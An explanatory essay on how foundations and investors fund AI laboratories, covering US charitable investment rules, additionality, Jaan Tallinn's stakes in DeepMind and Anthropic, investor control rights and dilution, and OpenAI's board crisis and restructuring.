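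Suppose the company has a 20 per cent chance of returning five times the investment after eight years, and otherwise returns nothing. On average, the foundation would get back only its 2 million. A venture fund that requires 25 per cent a year would need a success to return about 30 times the investment, because 1.25^8 is about 6 and only one such company in five succeeds. The fund would refuse these terms, and the thirty firms' decisions are evidence that others would too.

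This investment is much easier to justify. The company's promises connect the money to the charitable purpose, and the low expected return makes it believable that the foundation wasn't after a profit. The agreement to buy back the shares also helps, because the government says that an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose can be an important sign of the foundation's intent if the foundation sets it at the start. If an AI company unexpectedly bought the start-up for $400 million five years later, the foundation's large profit would not by itself undo the investment's status.

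The thirty refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because venture firms also turn down companies whose product doesn't work or whose founders are hard to deal with, and such a company would be no use to safety either. The foundation needs its own evidence that the tools are good. If the company raises more money, the foundation should also reassess whether buying more shares would be charitable, even if its first investment qualified, because commercial investors might be eager to buy by then.

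A foundation that wants certainty can ask the IRS for a private ruling, but foundations complained that this was slow and expensive. They asked for a quicker procedure and for permission to rely on rulings that other foundations had obtained, but the 2016 regulations included neither. No foundation needs a ruling before investing, so most can act on their lawyers' advice and keep careful records of why they invested. An AI safety investment will need more explanation than a housing loan because lawyers have fewer earlier cases to compare it with.

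### Limits on owning one business

A private foundation and its insiders, who include its large donors, its managers and their families, may together own no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. The limit is 35 per cent if unrelated people control the company. A foundation may keep up to 2 per cent however much its insiders own. If it goes over the limit and doesn't sell in time, it owes a tax of 10 per cent of the value of the excess.

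This rarely matters to an outside foundation that buys shares in a frontier lab, since even 2 per cent of a company worth 50 billion dollars would cost 1 billion. It matters a lot to founders. If a founder controls 40 per cent of the votes in an AI company and gives shares to a family foundation, the foundation can keep only 2 per cent of the company for the long term, though it generally has five years to sell the rest. The foundation also can't buy the shares from the founder, even at a fair price, because US law forbids nearly all sales between a foundation and its insiders.

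The foundation in the second invented case, which bought 25 per cent of a start-up, would also exceed the limit unless unrelated people controlled the company. But program-related investments don't count toward the limit, so a foundation that wants to own a large part of a small safety company has a strong reason to make sure its purchase passes the tests.

### Donor-advised funds, recoverable grants and British charities

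The donor-advised funds that Elon Musk used to support OpenAI belong to public charities, so neither the yearly payout rule nor the 10 per cent tax on dangerous investments applies to them. The limit on owning one business has applied to them since 2006, and it treats the donor and the donor's family as insiders. If the charity that runs the fund agrees to buy shares in a private company, any profit stays in the fund for future grants, and the donor can never take it out. If the charity instead gives a company a grant for a charitable project, it has to supervise how the company spends the money.

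A non-profit research group has no shares to sell, but a foundation or donor-advised fund can offer it a recoverable grant, which the group repays only if an agreed event happens, such as its income passing a certain level. The funder usually gets back no more than it gave. Suppose a donor makes recoverable grants of 250,000 dollars to each of four groups that test AI systems, and two of them later earn enough from contracts to repay. The donor then has 500,000 dollars for new grants, and the other two groups owe nothing. This works best for a group that may later have paying customers. A group that publishes theory for free will probably never repay, so the funder might as well make an ordinary grant.

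British law is more relaxed about charities seeking a profit. In 2016, Parliament gave most charities in England and Wales a power of social investment, which lets them use money both to further their purposes directly and to earn a financial return. The trustees must be satisfied that the investment is in the charity's interests, considering both the good it will do and the expected return. A British charity could therefore admit that it hoped to make money from the safety-tool company. Shares in the sought-after laboratory would be harder to justify, because the charity would still need to explain how buying them directly furthered its purpose.

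### Foundations that have bought shares in AI companies

Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit company. OpenAI (2019) named the foundation as an investor when it announced the company, and Fortune (2019) reported that the foundation invested in the initial round alongside the venture firm Khosla Ventures. Investors in that round could earn up to 100 times what they put in. They also had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result.

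OpenAI did not announce how much the foundation invested or by which route. The investment was arguably program-related, since the investors accepted a cap on their profits and put the mission first. But a venture firm invested in the same round, and a cap that allowed a hundredfold return required little sacrifice. The company was also legally a partnership, which complicates matters because the tax authorities treat a partnership's business as partly that of a foundation that invests in it.

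In the clearest American case, Mike Kubzansky heard in early 2024 that Anthropic was raising money. Kubzansky runs Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. He called someone he knew at Anthropic to ask whether it wanted a shareholder who cared about its mission. He was too late for that round, but ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table* reports that Anthropic soon told him about another opportunity. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares to repay its creditors.

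Kubzansky called the Ford Foundation and nearly a dozen others. Ford invested 5 million dollars, Omidyar Network 1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation 1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares at about 30 dollars each, in a sale worth 884 million dollars. Omidyar Network (2024) put the purchase at just under 50,000 shares, which matches its own 1.5 million dollars at that price.

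The three organisations used their standard investment pools and negotiated no special terms. Ford had 16 billion dollars and had set aside 1 billion of it for mission investments. Leaders of Ford and Omidyar Network wrote in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024) that they wanted investments that would both make money and benefit society. That is a good reason for a mission-related investment. It would have weakened a claim that the investment was program-related, because they had stated a profit motive and were buying shares that commercial investors also wanted.

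Other non-profits have invested directly in AI companies. Jed McCaleb's Astera, for example, bought shares in Imbue. Imbue says that Nvidia and several technology executives invested in the same round. Alongside such investors, Astera would have needed some unusual terms to present its stake as charity.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, invested in Anthropic much earlier than Ford did. Anthropic listed it among the investors in its first round, which raised 124 million dollars in 2021. It also took part in the next round, of 580 million, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. Because the centre was Swiss, the American tests for private foundations did not govern its decision. It had about 200 million dollars in assets by July 2022, when it was renamed Polaris Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and it gave away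 about 30 million dollars in 2025, some of it for work on preventing the misuse of AI, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

The Swiss centre bought new shares, so its money went to Anthropic when most venture firms were turning the company down. The 7.5 million dollars from Ford and its partners went instead to FTX's creditors. A couple of the foundations that Kubzansky called declined to join because they doubted that the purchase would do any good, and they asked him why Anthropic needed their money when it already had plenty.

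## Whether a safety-minded investor changes what gets built

The foundations that turned Kubzansky down had a reasonable objection. Without Ford and its partners, FTX would almost certainly have sold the same Anthropic shares to somebody else, and Anthropic's researchers would have done the same work. Any good the purchase did came from changing who owned the shares.

### Money that would have come anyway

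People who invest for social benefit use "additionality" to mean the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. Paul Brest and Kelly Born set out a strict version in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2013, in which an investment has an impact only if it increases the amount or quality of the good a company does. A company that makes anti-malaria bed nets may save many lives, but an investor in it adds nothing if a bank would have supplied the same money on the same terms.

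Grants usually pass this test, and so do investments on generous terms, because an ordinary investor wouldn't have offered them. An investor who wants a full market return has a harder time passing, because if the shares are a good buy, investors who care only about profit should want them too. Brest and Born think a socially minded buyer contributes nothing when buying shares in large companies on the stock market. Anthropic became such a company on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq. A charity that buys them there pays another shareholder, just as Ford paid FTX's creditors.

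An investor can make more difference in private markets than in public ones. Other investors may not have heard of a company, or may be too sceptical about it, think the deal too small to be worth checking, or see no way to sell their shares later. Someone who understands the company better can then earn a full return while providing money it would not otherwise have had. Investors can also help by waiting longer for a return, guaranteeing a loan or agreeing to be repaid after everyone else. In 2010, DeepMind faced sceptical investors and offered them no obvious way to sell their shares, so a patient investor who understood the research could make a large difference. A laboratory with three times as many offers as it needs does not depend on such an investor.

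Audrey Choi, replying to Brest and Born, argued that mainstream investors still do some good by moving money out of harmful or neutral companies and into useful ones, even if the effect is smaller. This is plausible if a large share of the market moves together, because the companies left behind must then offer better terms to raise money. Safety-minded investors supply far too little of the money in AI to have that effect alone. Brest later told ImpactAlpha that impact investors "can readily delude themselves" about whether they are having any effect.

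### The accounting

If an investor puts in I dollars, and a share d of that replaces money others would have put in, the project gains only (1 − d)I dollars. The other investors still have dI dollars, which they will use for something else.

If a safety-minded investor puts 10 million dollars into an AI laboratory and d, the share that replaces money other investors would have put in, is 90 per cent, the laboratory has 1 million more to spend than it would have had. The other investors' 9 million goes elsewhere. If d is 10 per cent, the laboratory gains 9 million and 1 million goes elsewhere.

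Some of the money pushed out may go to the laboratory's rivals, because a venture fund that misses out on one AI company may well look for another, and many investors already own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column of the table assumes that a third of the money goes to rivals, but that fraction is invented.

| Share replaced (d) | New money for the laboratory | Money pushed elsewhere | Part that reaches rivals |
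|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1 million | $9 million | $3 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| 10% | $9 million | $1 million | $0.3 million |

At 90 per cent, the investment gives rival laboratories three times as much new money as it gives the one the investor chose. An investor who chose a laboratory because it was safer could end up helping its rivals more.

An investment can also attract money from other investors. The Packard Foundation bought 1 million dollars of shares in a sustainable forestry company, then lent it 10 million at low interest, partly to show mainstream investors that such forestry could be profitable. If an investment of 10 million attracts another 5 million, d is minus 50 per cent and the company has 15 million more than it would otherwise have had. The extra money is welcome in forestry, but in AI it may come from investors who don't care about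 safety, which was the concern in the forum post about the Vicarious deal.

Often a laboratory would have raised the money from someone else, but later, so the investor's contribution is the time saved. Saving six months of fundraising could have been decisive for DeepMind when it nearly missed its payroll, but it would mean little to a company with several billion dollars in the bank.

Nobody can observe d directly, but an investor can ask how long the company has been looking for money, how many offers it has turned down, and whether it would sell more shares if more people wanted them. The founders know most about this, but they have a reason to tell every investor that the investor's money is essential.

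### New money that does harm

The test so far assumes that the company does good. But an AI laboratory with more money can hire more researchers and rent more computers, and may develop dangerous capabilities sooner. If v is the good that each new dollar does, the effect of the funding is (1 − d)I × v, and v can be negative. Greater additionality makes the effect larger, whether it is good or bad. The same investment does nine times as much good or harm at d = 10 per cent as at d = 90 per cent.

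Investors in AI companies often say that the companies would have found the money anyway. This is a fair defence against the charge of speeding up AI, but it reduces the investor's credit for the company's safety research by the same proportion. An investor can't estimate the harm by assuming that other funders would have replaced 90 per cent of the money, then estimate the benefit by assuming they would have replaced only 10 per cent.

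Jaan Tallinn said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast in April 2026 that "sign uncertainties are everywhere". He meant that people who try to make AI safer can be much more confident that their work will have an effect than that the effect will be good. He added that many techniques developed by safety researchers have also helped make AI more capable.

Tallinn guessed that the world was spending about 1 trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure and less than 1 billion on safety. On those very rough figures, another 10 million dollars would increase spending on safety by at least 1 per cent and spending on infrastructure by a thousandth of 1 per cent. An investor who buys shares in a laboratory usually can't choose which of the two the money pays for.

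### Tallinn's hundred start-ups

Few people have tried to influence AI by investing for as long as Tallinn has. The Estonian programmer made his first fortune from Skype. In March 2009, a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky convinced him that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he later put more than 100 million dollars into more than 100 start-ups, including AI companies. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

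That is a plan to invest where d is high. Tallinn expected the companies to find money with or without him, and he wanted to own shares that somebody indifferent to the danger would otherwise have owned. The plan can work without changing a company's budget, but only if it matters to the company who its shareholders are. He gave a modest version of the same reason to an Estonian newspaper, saying that he invests in AI companies so that he can be there and talk to people (quoted in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*).

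Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first round, invested in the next two and ended up owning about 1 per cent of the company. He also sat on its board. At the reported sale price of 650 million dollars, that stake was worth about 6.5 million, and after the sale he was no longer a shareholder.

With OpenAI he tried a different approach, offering to pay for its safety research and meeting regularly with Dario Amodei, who then worked there. Semafor reports that he ultimately put in no money. An earlier profile, *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), calls him an early backer of OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with Semafor's later and more detailed account.

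Kahn describes a smaller case in which Tallinn's money probably did change what a company worked on. Tallinn owned almost 9 per cent of Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. In 2018 and 2020 he also donated cryptocurrency worth about 750,000 dollars at the time to the company for safety research. Faculty used the money to help hire several specialists, who worked on making AI systems fair, private, reliable and easier to explain. Tallinn hoped that methods for explaining a medical AI's decisions might one day help people understand the intentions of a system smarter than they are.

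Faculty might have hired some of these people anyway, since a British government body paid it to review methods for making AI fair. But investors looking for a profit had little reason to fund the whole programme, so d was probably low. The gift was also for a specific kind of work, whereas the company could spend money from selling shares however it thought best.

### Anthropic's first round

Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first round, which raised 124 million dollars. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's valuation in that round at 623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about 461 million, citing the data company PitchBook.

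AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists the other main investors as James McClave of Infotech, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Anthropic mentioned others without naming them. It said it would focus on research for the time being and wanted to make large models more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback. The investors were therefore paying for an organization much closer to a research institute than to the company that later sold Claude to businesses.

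Tallinn put about 60 million dollars into Anthropic over two rounds, according to CzechCrunch, which cites Forbes. That is less than a tenth of the 704 million dollars the two rounds raised. The first raised 124 million, and the second, in 2022, raised 580 million and was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, according to Anthropic. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* exaggerates Tallinn's contribution by crediting him with the entire 124 million.

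How much of the first round was additional depends on whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, and two people in a position to know disagree about that. Anjney Midha says more than twenty venture firms rejected the company. Tallinn has told critics that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative scenarios Anthropic would have had venture funding from the start, perhaps at a better price. He thinks the founders didn't want venture funds' need for profit to shape their early strategy.

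Both accounts may be true. A company that twenty firms have rejected can still find another investor, and some of the twenty might have invested at a lower price. But the accounts suggest very different values of d. If venture funds would have replaced 90 per cent of the first round, the round gave Anthropic 12.4 million dollars that it would not otherwise have had, compared with 111.6 million if they would have replaced only 10 per cent.

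Tallinn's own additionality may also differ from the group's. At least three of the named investors (Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Swiss centre) were also funding work on the dangers of AI. Suppose three such investors each put in 20 million dollars, and the other two would have replaced the money of any one who dropped out. No single investor's money would then have changed the total. But if outsiders would have replaced only a tenth of the 60 million, the three together gave the company 54 million that it would not otherwise have had. Tallinn accepts that the criticism of him is fair if his policy is judged by what happens when everyone in his position adopts it.

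Tallinn's return on the investment is weak evidence about d. Several rounds of dilution had reduced his stake to about 1.15 per cent by the time Anthropic listed its shares. At the offering price of 83 dollars a share, it was worth 15.6 billion dollars, or about 260 times what he paid. This gain shows that the early price was low in hindsight, but not that nobody else would have paid it, though other investors may have hesitated even at that price. NDTV Profit repeats a CNBC report that Tallinn did not expect to make money from Anthropic. If so, he was willing to accept worse terms than a venture fund would, but a fund more optimistic about profits might still have taken his place.

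### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He was glad to have a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", because another developer could increase competition and speed up AI development.

In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company never signs petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting in public. By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a new model.

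The letter was a good test of Tallinn's strategy. He had bought shares so that the owners would include someone who cared about the danger, but the companies refused to sign when he wanted them to give up something valuable. One refusal is only limited evidence of how a company behaves, though, and Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other laboratory he had seen.

Tallinn's later statements are more favorable to Anthropic, but no more hopeful about investors' influence. When critics pressed him, he said he had tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest and could not see that it was obviously better. In the April 2026 interview with Hsu, he called Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, then its most capable model, the first serious counterexample to his view that the companies would not regulate themselves. When Hsu asked whether he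 had played a part in the decision, Tallinn said he hadn't, at least not directly, and that each stakeholder had less influence as the company grew. He had declined a seat on Anthropic's board at the start. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

The Mythos delay is therefore evidence for the value of having a company like Anthropic. It is little evidence for the value of displacing investors who don't care about safety, because the managers made the decision and Tallinn learned nothing from it about his power as a shareholder.

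### Whether a careful competitor helps

People who defend funding Anthropic argue that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for at least one leading company to take the danger seriously. Its researchers can study the most capable models without a rival's permission. Tallinn credited Anthropic for Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles.

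A careful company can also show others that restraint is viable. Tallinn hopes that the Mythos delay will ease the pressure on other companies to release quickly. An earlier delay did not ease it. He says that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much sooner but waited because of safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 anyway, and the race sped up. Competitors can follow a careful company's example or take advantage of its delay, and which they do may depend on how far ahead the company is.

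Governments may also listen to a developer that asks for rules that would cost it money. Tallinn was encouraged that Amodei and Demis Hassabis both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. But people may suspect the motives of a company with products to sell. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily follow them. A non-profit with nothing to sell would have found that charge easier to answer, though perhaps fewer politicians would have listened to it.

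The opponents' best evidence comes from Tallinn himself. On Hsu's podcast, he said that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the lead to make the technology safer. The plan failed when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others. Staff and ideas move between the companies, so none gets far ahead, and one that slows down drops out of the race. On this account, Anthropic helped create the competition that now makes it hard for Anthropic to slow down.

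But Hassabis's plan was already in trouble before 2021. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020, and xAI would probably have appeared even without Anthropic. A new competitor does more damage when it joins two others than when it joins seven, and Anthropic was an early addition, though not the first.

Critics also doubt that a company can stay careful once so much money depends on it. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted they would not be happy about it, according to Fortune (2026). Asking this suggests that Anthropic's leaders take the problem seriously but don't assume their employees would accept the loss. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September 2026, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic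 of rushing ahead. He is only one former employee, though he is unusual in having worked at both companies.

An investor can lend a company respectability even if d is 100 per cent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias him in its favour. Around the time he invested, Tallinn discussed this objection with Yudkowsky. He thinks it possible, though unclear, that having investors who shared its concerns helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

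Tallinn's remarks about recruitment suggest that this effect is important. He said on the podcast that researchers trust a leader who admits that AI is dangerous more than one who dismisses the idea. He sees the large sums Mark Zuckerberg has paid for AI researchers as some evidence that dismissing the danger makes hiring more expensive. If he is right, a reputation for safety helps a laboratory compete for researchers, and an investor known for worrying about AI adds to that reputation without providing extra money.

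Suppose each extra month of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a new laboratory brings dangerous AI three months closer, its safety research and good example have to lower the chance by more than 0.3 points to reduce the overall risk. If it brings dangerous AI only a week closer, the reduction needed is less than a tenth as large. No experiment has measured any of these numbers, so people have to guess them, and those who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether it should exist.

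### The histories that did not happen

What Anthropic's first investors changed depends on what would have happened without them. If venture funds would have paid for the same company with the same staff, the investors changed its ownership, who now has the profits to give away, and perhaps some of its early priorities. If the company would have started a year later with less money, they helped it develop faster. If Amodei's group would otherwise have given up and stayed at OpenAI, Anthropic exists because of the investors.

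Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it did not care enough about safety. Their departure could have made OpenAI less careful. That would weaken the most common argument for Anthropic, that it is more careful than OpenAI, because some of the difference would be a result of their leaving. If they had stayed, they might have slowed OpenAI down, or they might have lost every argument and helped it build more powerful models. We can't tell which by comparing the two companies today.

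The speed of AI since 2021 is equally poor evidence against the investors. Competition from Claude has probably pushed other developers to move faster, but ChatGPT came from OpenAI, and many companies were already buying more computing power. Anthropic's rapid growth also took far more money than its first round, which supplied less than a thousandth of what the company had raised before its listing. A small early investment can matter more than a large later one, but only if nobody else would have provided the early money.

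Letters and emails from 2021 could settle a good part of this. If they showed that Anthropic had turned down firm offers from venture funds, d was high and Tallinn's account is right. If the founders were instead running out of people to ask, the first investors deserve much more blame or credit. Either way, v would still be in dispute, because no document from 2021 can show what OpenAI, Google and the rest would have done over the next five years without Anthropic.

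## What control investors and donors can get, and how long it lasts

Even Jaan Tallinn, an early shareholder in Anthropic, doubts he can make the company do anything it doesn't want to do. An investor's power depends on the terms they negotiate before paying and on how many shares the company sells afterwards.

### Rights that come with the money

Someone with 10 per cent of a company's votes can tip a close election of directors but can't outvote a united majority. An investor who leads a funding round therefore often asks for the right to appoint a director. Directors choose the chief executive, approve budgets and decide whether to recommend a sale of the company. But one director on a board of seven needs three allies to win a vote, and has a legal duty to the company, not to the investor who appointed them.

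An investor without a board seat may be able to send an observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. Investors also negotiate information rights, which usually cover accounts and budgets. Accounts reveal little about whether a new model is dangerous, so an investor who cares about safety would have to ask specifically for safety test results.

A veto lets its holder block certain decisions without controlling the rest. Venture investors commonly have one over the creation of shares that outrank theirs. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives OpenAI's nonprofit broader vetoes. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, or create most kinds of new voting shares. An outside investor could ask for the same vetoes, but the nonprofit already controlled the company when it got them, and few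 investors start with that much control.

Investors also settle in advance what happens if somebody offers to buy the company. They may get the right to sell alongside the founders at the same price. Many accept a "drag-along" clause, which allows a majority that likes an offer to force everyone else to sell. A safety-minded investor with a small stake who has accepted this clause can't stop a sale to a careless buyer.

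Donors have no shares for a later round to dilute, but a large donor can ask for a seat on a nonprofit's board.

### What later rounds do to a stake

Suppose an investor owns a share s of a company, and a new round leaves the new investors with a fraction d of it. (Here d is the fraction of the company sold, not the share of an investment that replaces other people's money.) The old owners together keep 1 − d, and each loses the same proportion, so the investor now owns s(1 − d). After k rounds of the same size, the investor owns

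s(1 − d)^k.

After five rounds that each sell 20 per cent, a 10 per cent stake becomes 10 × 0.8^5, or about 3.3 per cent.

| Fraction sold in each round | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

New shares for employees dilute the investor in the same way.

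Some investors negotiate the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, but to do so they must supply that percentage of the money raised in every round. Anthropic raised 107.3 billion dollars from its stock-market listing and a private sale to six technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Keeping a stake of 1.15 per cent, about the size of Tallinn's, would have cost roughly 1.2 billion dollars, twenty times what he had invested in the company's first two rounds.

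Dilution can also end a right altogether. For instance, a contract may give an investor a board seat only while they own at least 5 per cent of the company. If each funding round dilutes existing shareholders by 20 per cent, an investor who started with 10 per cent would lose the seat after the fourth round. A stock market listing usually ends any remaining special rights, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones then.

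Rights attached to a special class of share last longer. If one share elects a majority of the board, the company can sell any number of ordinary shares without weakening that right. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created such shares, but neither gave them to an outside investor.

### Two board seats and a promise from Google

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 30 million dollars over three years, which was more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, and he left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. The grant therefore gave Open Philanthropy one board vote and about four years of access. It is hard to name a decision that Karnofsky changed, though a director's influence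 is often not visible to the public.

Tallinn declined a seat on Anthropic's board but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had earlier run the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser got the seat and left in 2024, when Anthropic's trust began to appoint directors. The arrangement gave Tallinn no lasting claim on a seat, but it let someone with long experience of arguments about AI risk hear the company's plans, which may have been quite valuable while Anthropic was small.

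DeepMind's founders bargained for independent oversight of their technology when Google bought the company in 2014. Google agreed to create an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's work out of military use. The board met once, in 2015. Elon Musk attended and helped found OpenAI later that year, so Google had some reason to be wary of outside overseers.

After Google bought DeepMind, the founders spent several years asking for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. The founders' bargaining position had been strongest before the sale, when Facebook was also bidding. Once Google owned all the shares, they could threaten to leave, but they had no vote or veto to enforce what they thought Google had promised.

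### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI's founders tried to keep control in the nonprofit by selling investors only a claim on profits. In the company they set up in 2019, first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

The cap was loose enough for a venture fund to accept if the fund thought OpenAI would succeed within about a decade or had better odds than one in ten. The fund in the earlier example requires a return of 25 per cent a year and backs a project with one-in-ten odds. A success must therefore pay 93 times the stake after ten years, which is just under the cap, but 284 times after fifteen.

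The nonprofit's directors managed the company directly, and OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI it built. Investors could not vote for the directors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and a former employee who had campaigned against the later changes. The directors could change the structure, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue them if they neglected the charity's mission.

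Investors still had influence because OpenAI needed their money. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had put in more than 13 billion dollars since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49 per cent of the profits. Microsoft also supplied most of OpenAI's computing power.

### The five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so, and the structure was designed so that they would not answer to shareholders.

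Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited by Not For Private Gain. Altman was back in charge within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave the board.

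Although the directors could dismiss the chief executive, almost all the staff could have left for Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with little of value. An AI company's most valuable asset is its staff, and they can resign, which limits how far anyone can rely on a board to restrain the company.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly, giving employees almost no explanation and failing to prepare Microsoft for the news. A board that had documented its complaints and found a credible successor might have kept enough of the staff for the dismissal to stand. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that legal control is insufficient than that it is useless.

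Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's new board and gave it up in July 2024. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return also started OpenAI's effort to restructure.

### OpenAI sells ordinary shares

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company and run charitable programmes in health, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough capital.

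Investors had put pressure on OpenAI to restructure. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars. It had no power to rewrite OpenAI's rules, but it told its shareholders that the sum could fall to 20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The attorneys general objected to the nonprofit's loss of control, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit would both control the company and own shares in it. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company, worth about 130 billion dollars, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining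 47 per cent. The restructuring also removed the caps on profits, so all these shareholders now owned ordinary equity.

The foundation controls the company through special shares, called Class N, that let it appoint every director. Its stake was 26 per cent at closing, and later funding rounds dilute it. If the company sold 20 per cent of itself in each of two rounds, the stake would fall to about 16.6 per cent, but the foundation could still appoint every director.

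Dilution weakens the foundation's hold over directors once it has appointed them. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, as the foundation can, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says only the foundation has that power. If every share has one vote and the foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90 per cent of the other shares would have had to support it when the foundation owned 26 per cent. At 16.6 per cent, about 80 per cent would have to. Shareholders can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, and the foundation chooses the replacements, so shareholders could disrupt the board more easily than take control of it.

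### Who can enforce OpenAI's promises

OpenAI accepted several conditions in return for the attorneys general agreeing not to object. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

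The California Attorney General can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control, but the attorney general can't veto the change. If the foundation decided to give up its Class N shares, as the agreement allows, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop it. Investors and donors can't enforce the agreement themselves. Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether a donor could have prevented the changes in some other way.

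Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. All its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the change took effect, so they appointed themselves. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's directors did try to in 2023, but their defeat still supports his conclusion.

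OpenAI says that having some directors serve on both boards avoids fragmented governance. It agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board, and directors who serve on both must take annual training on their duties to each. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings said she and her Californian counterpart would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. That commitment matters because an attorney general can sue without owning shares, but it also means the safeguards depend on elected officials having the staff, expertise and will to challenge one of the most valuable companies in their states.

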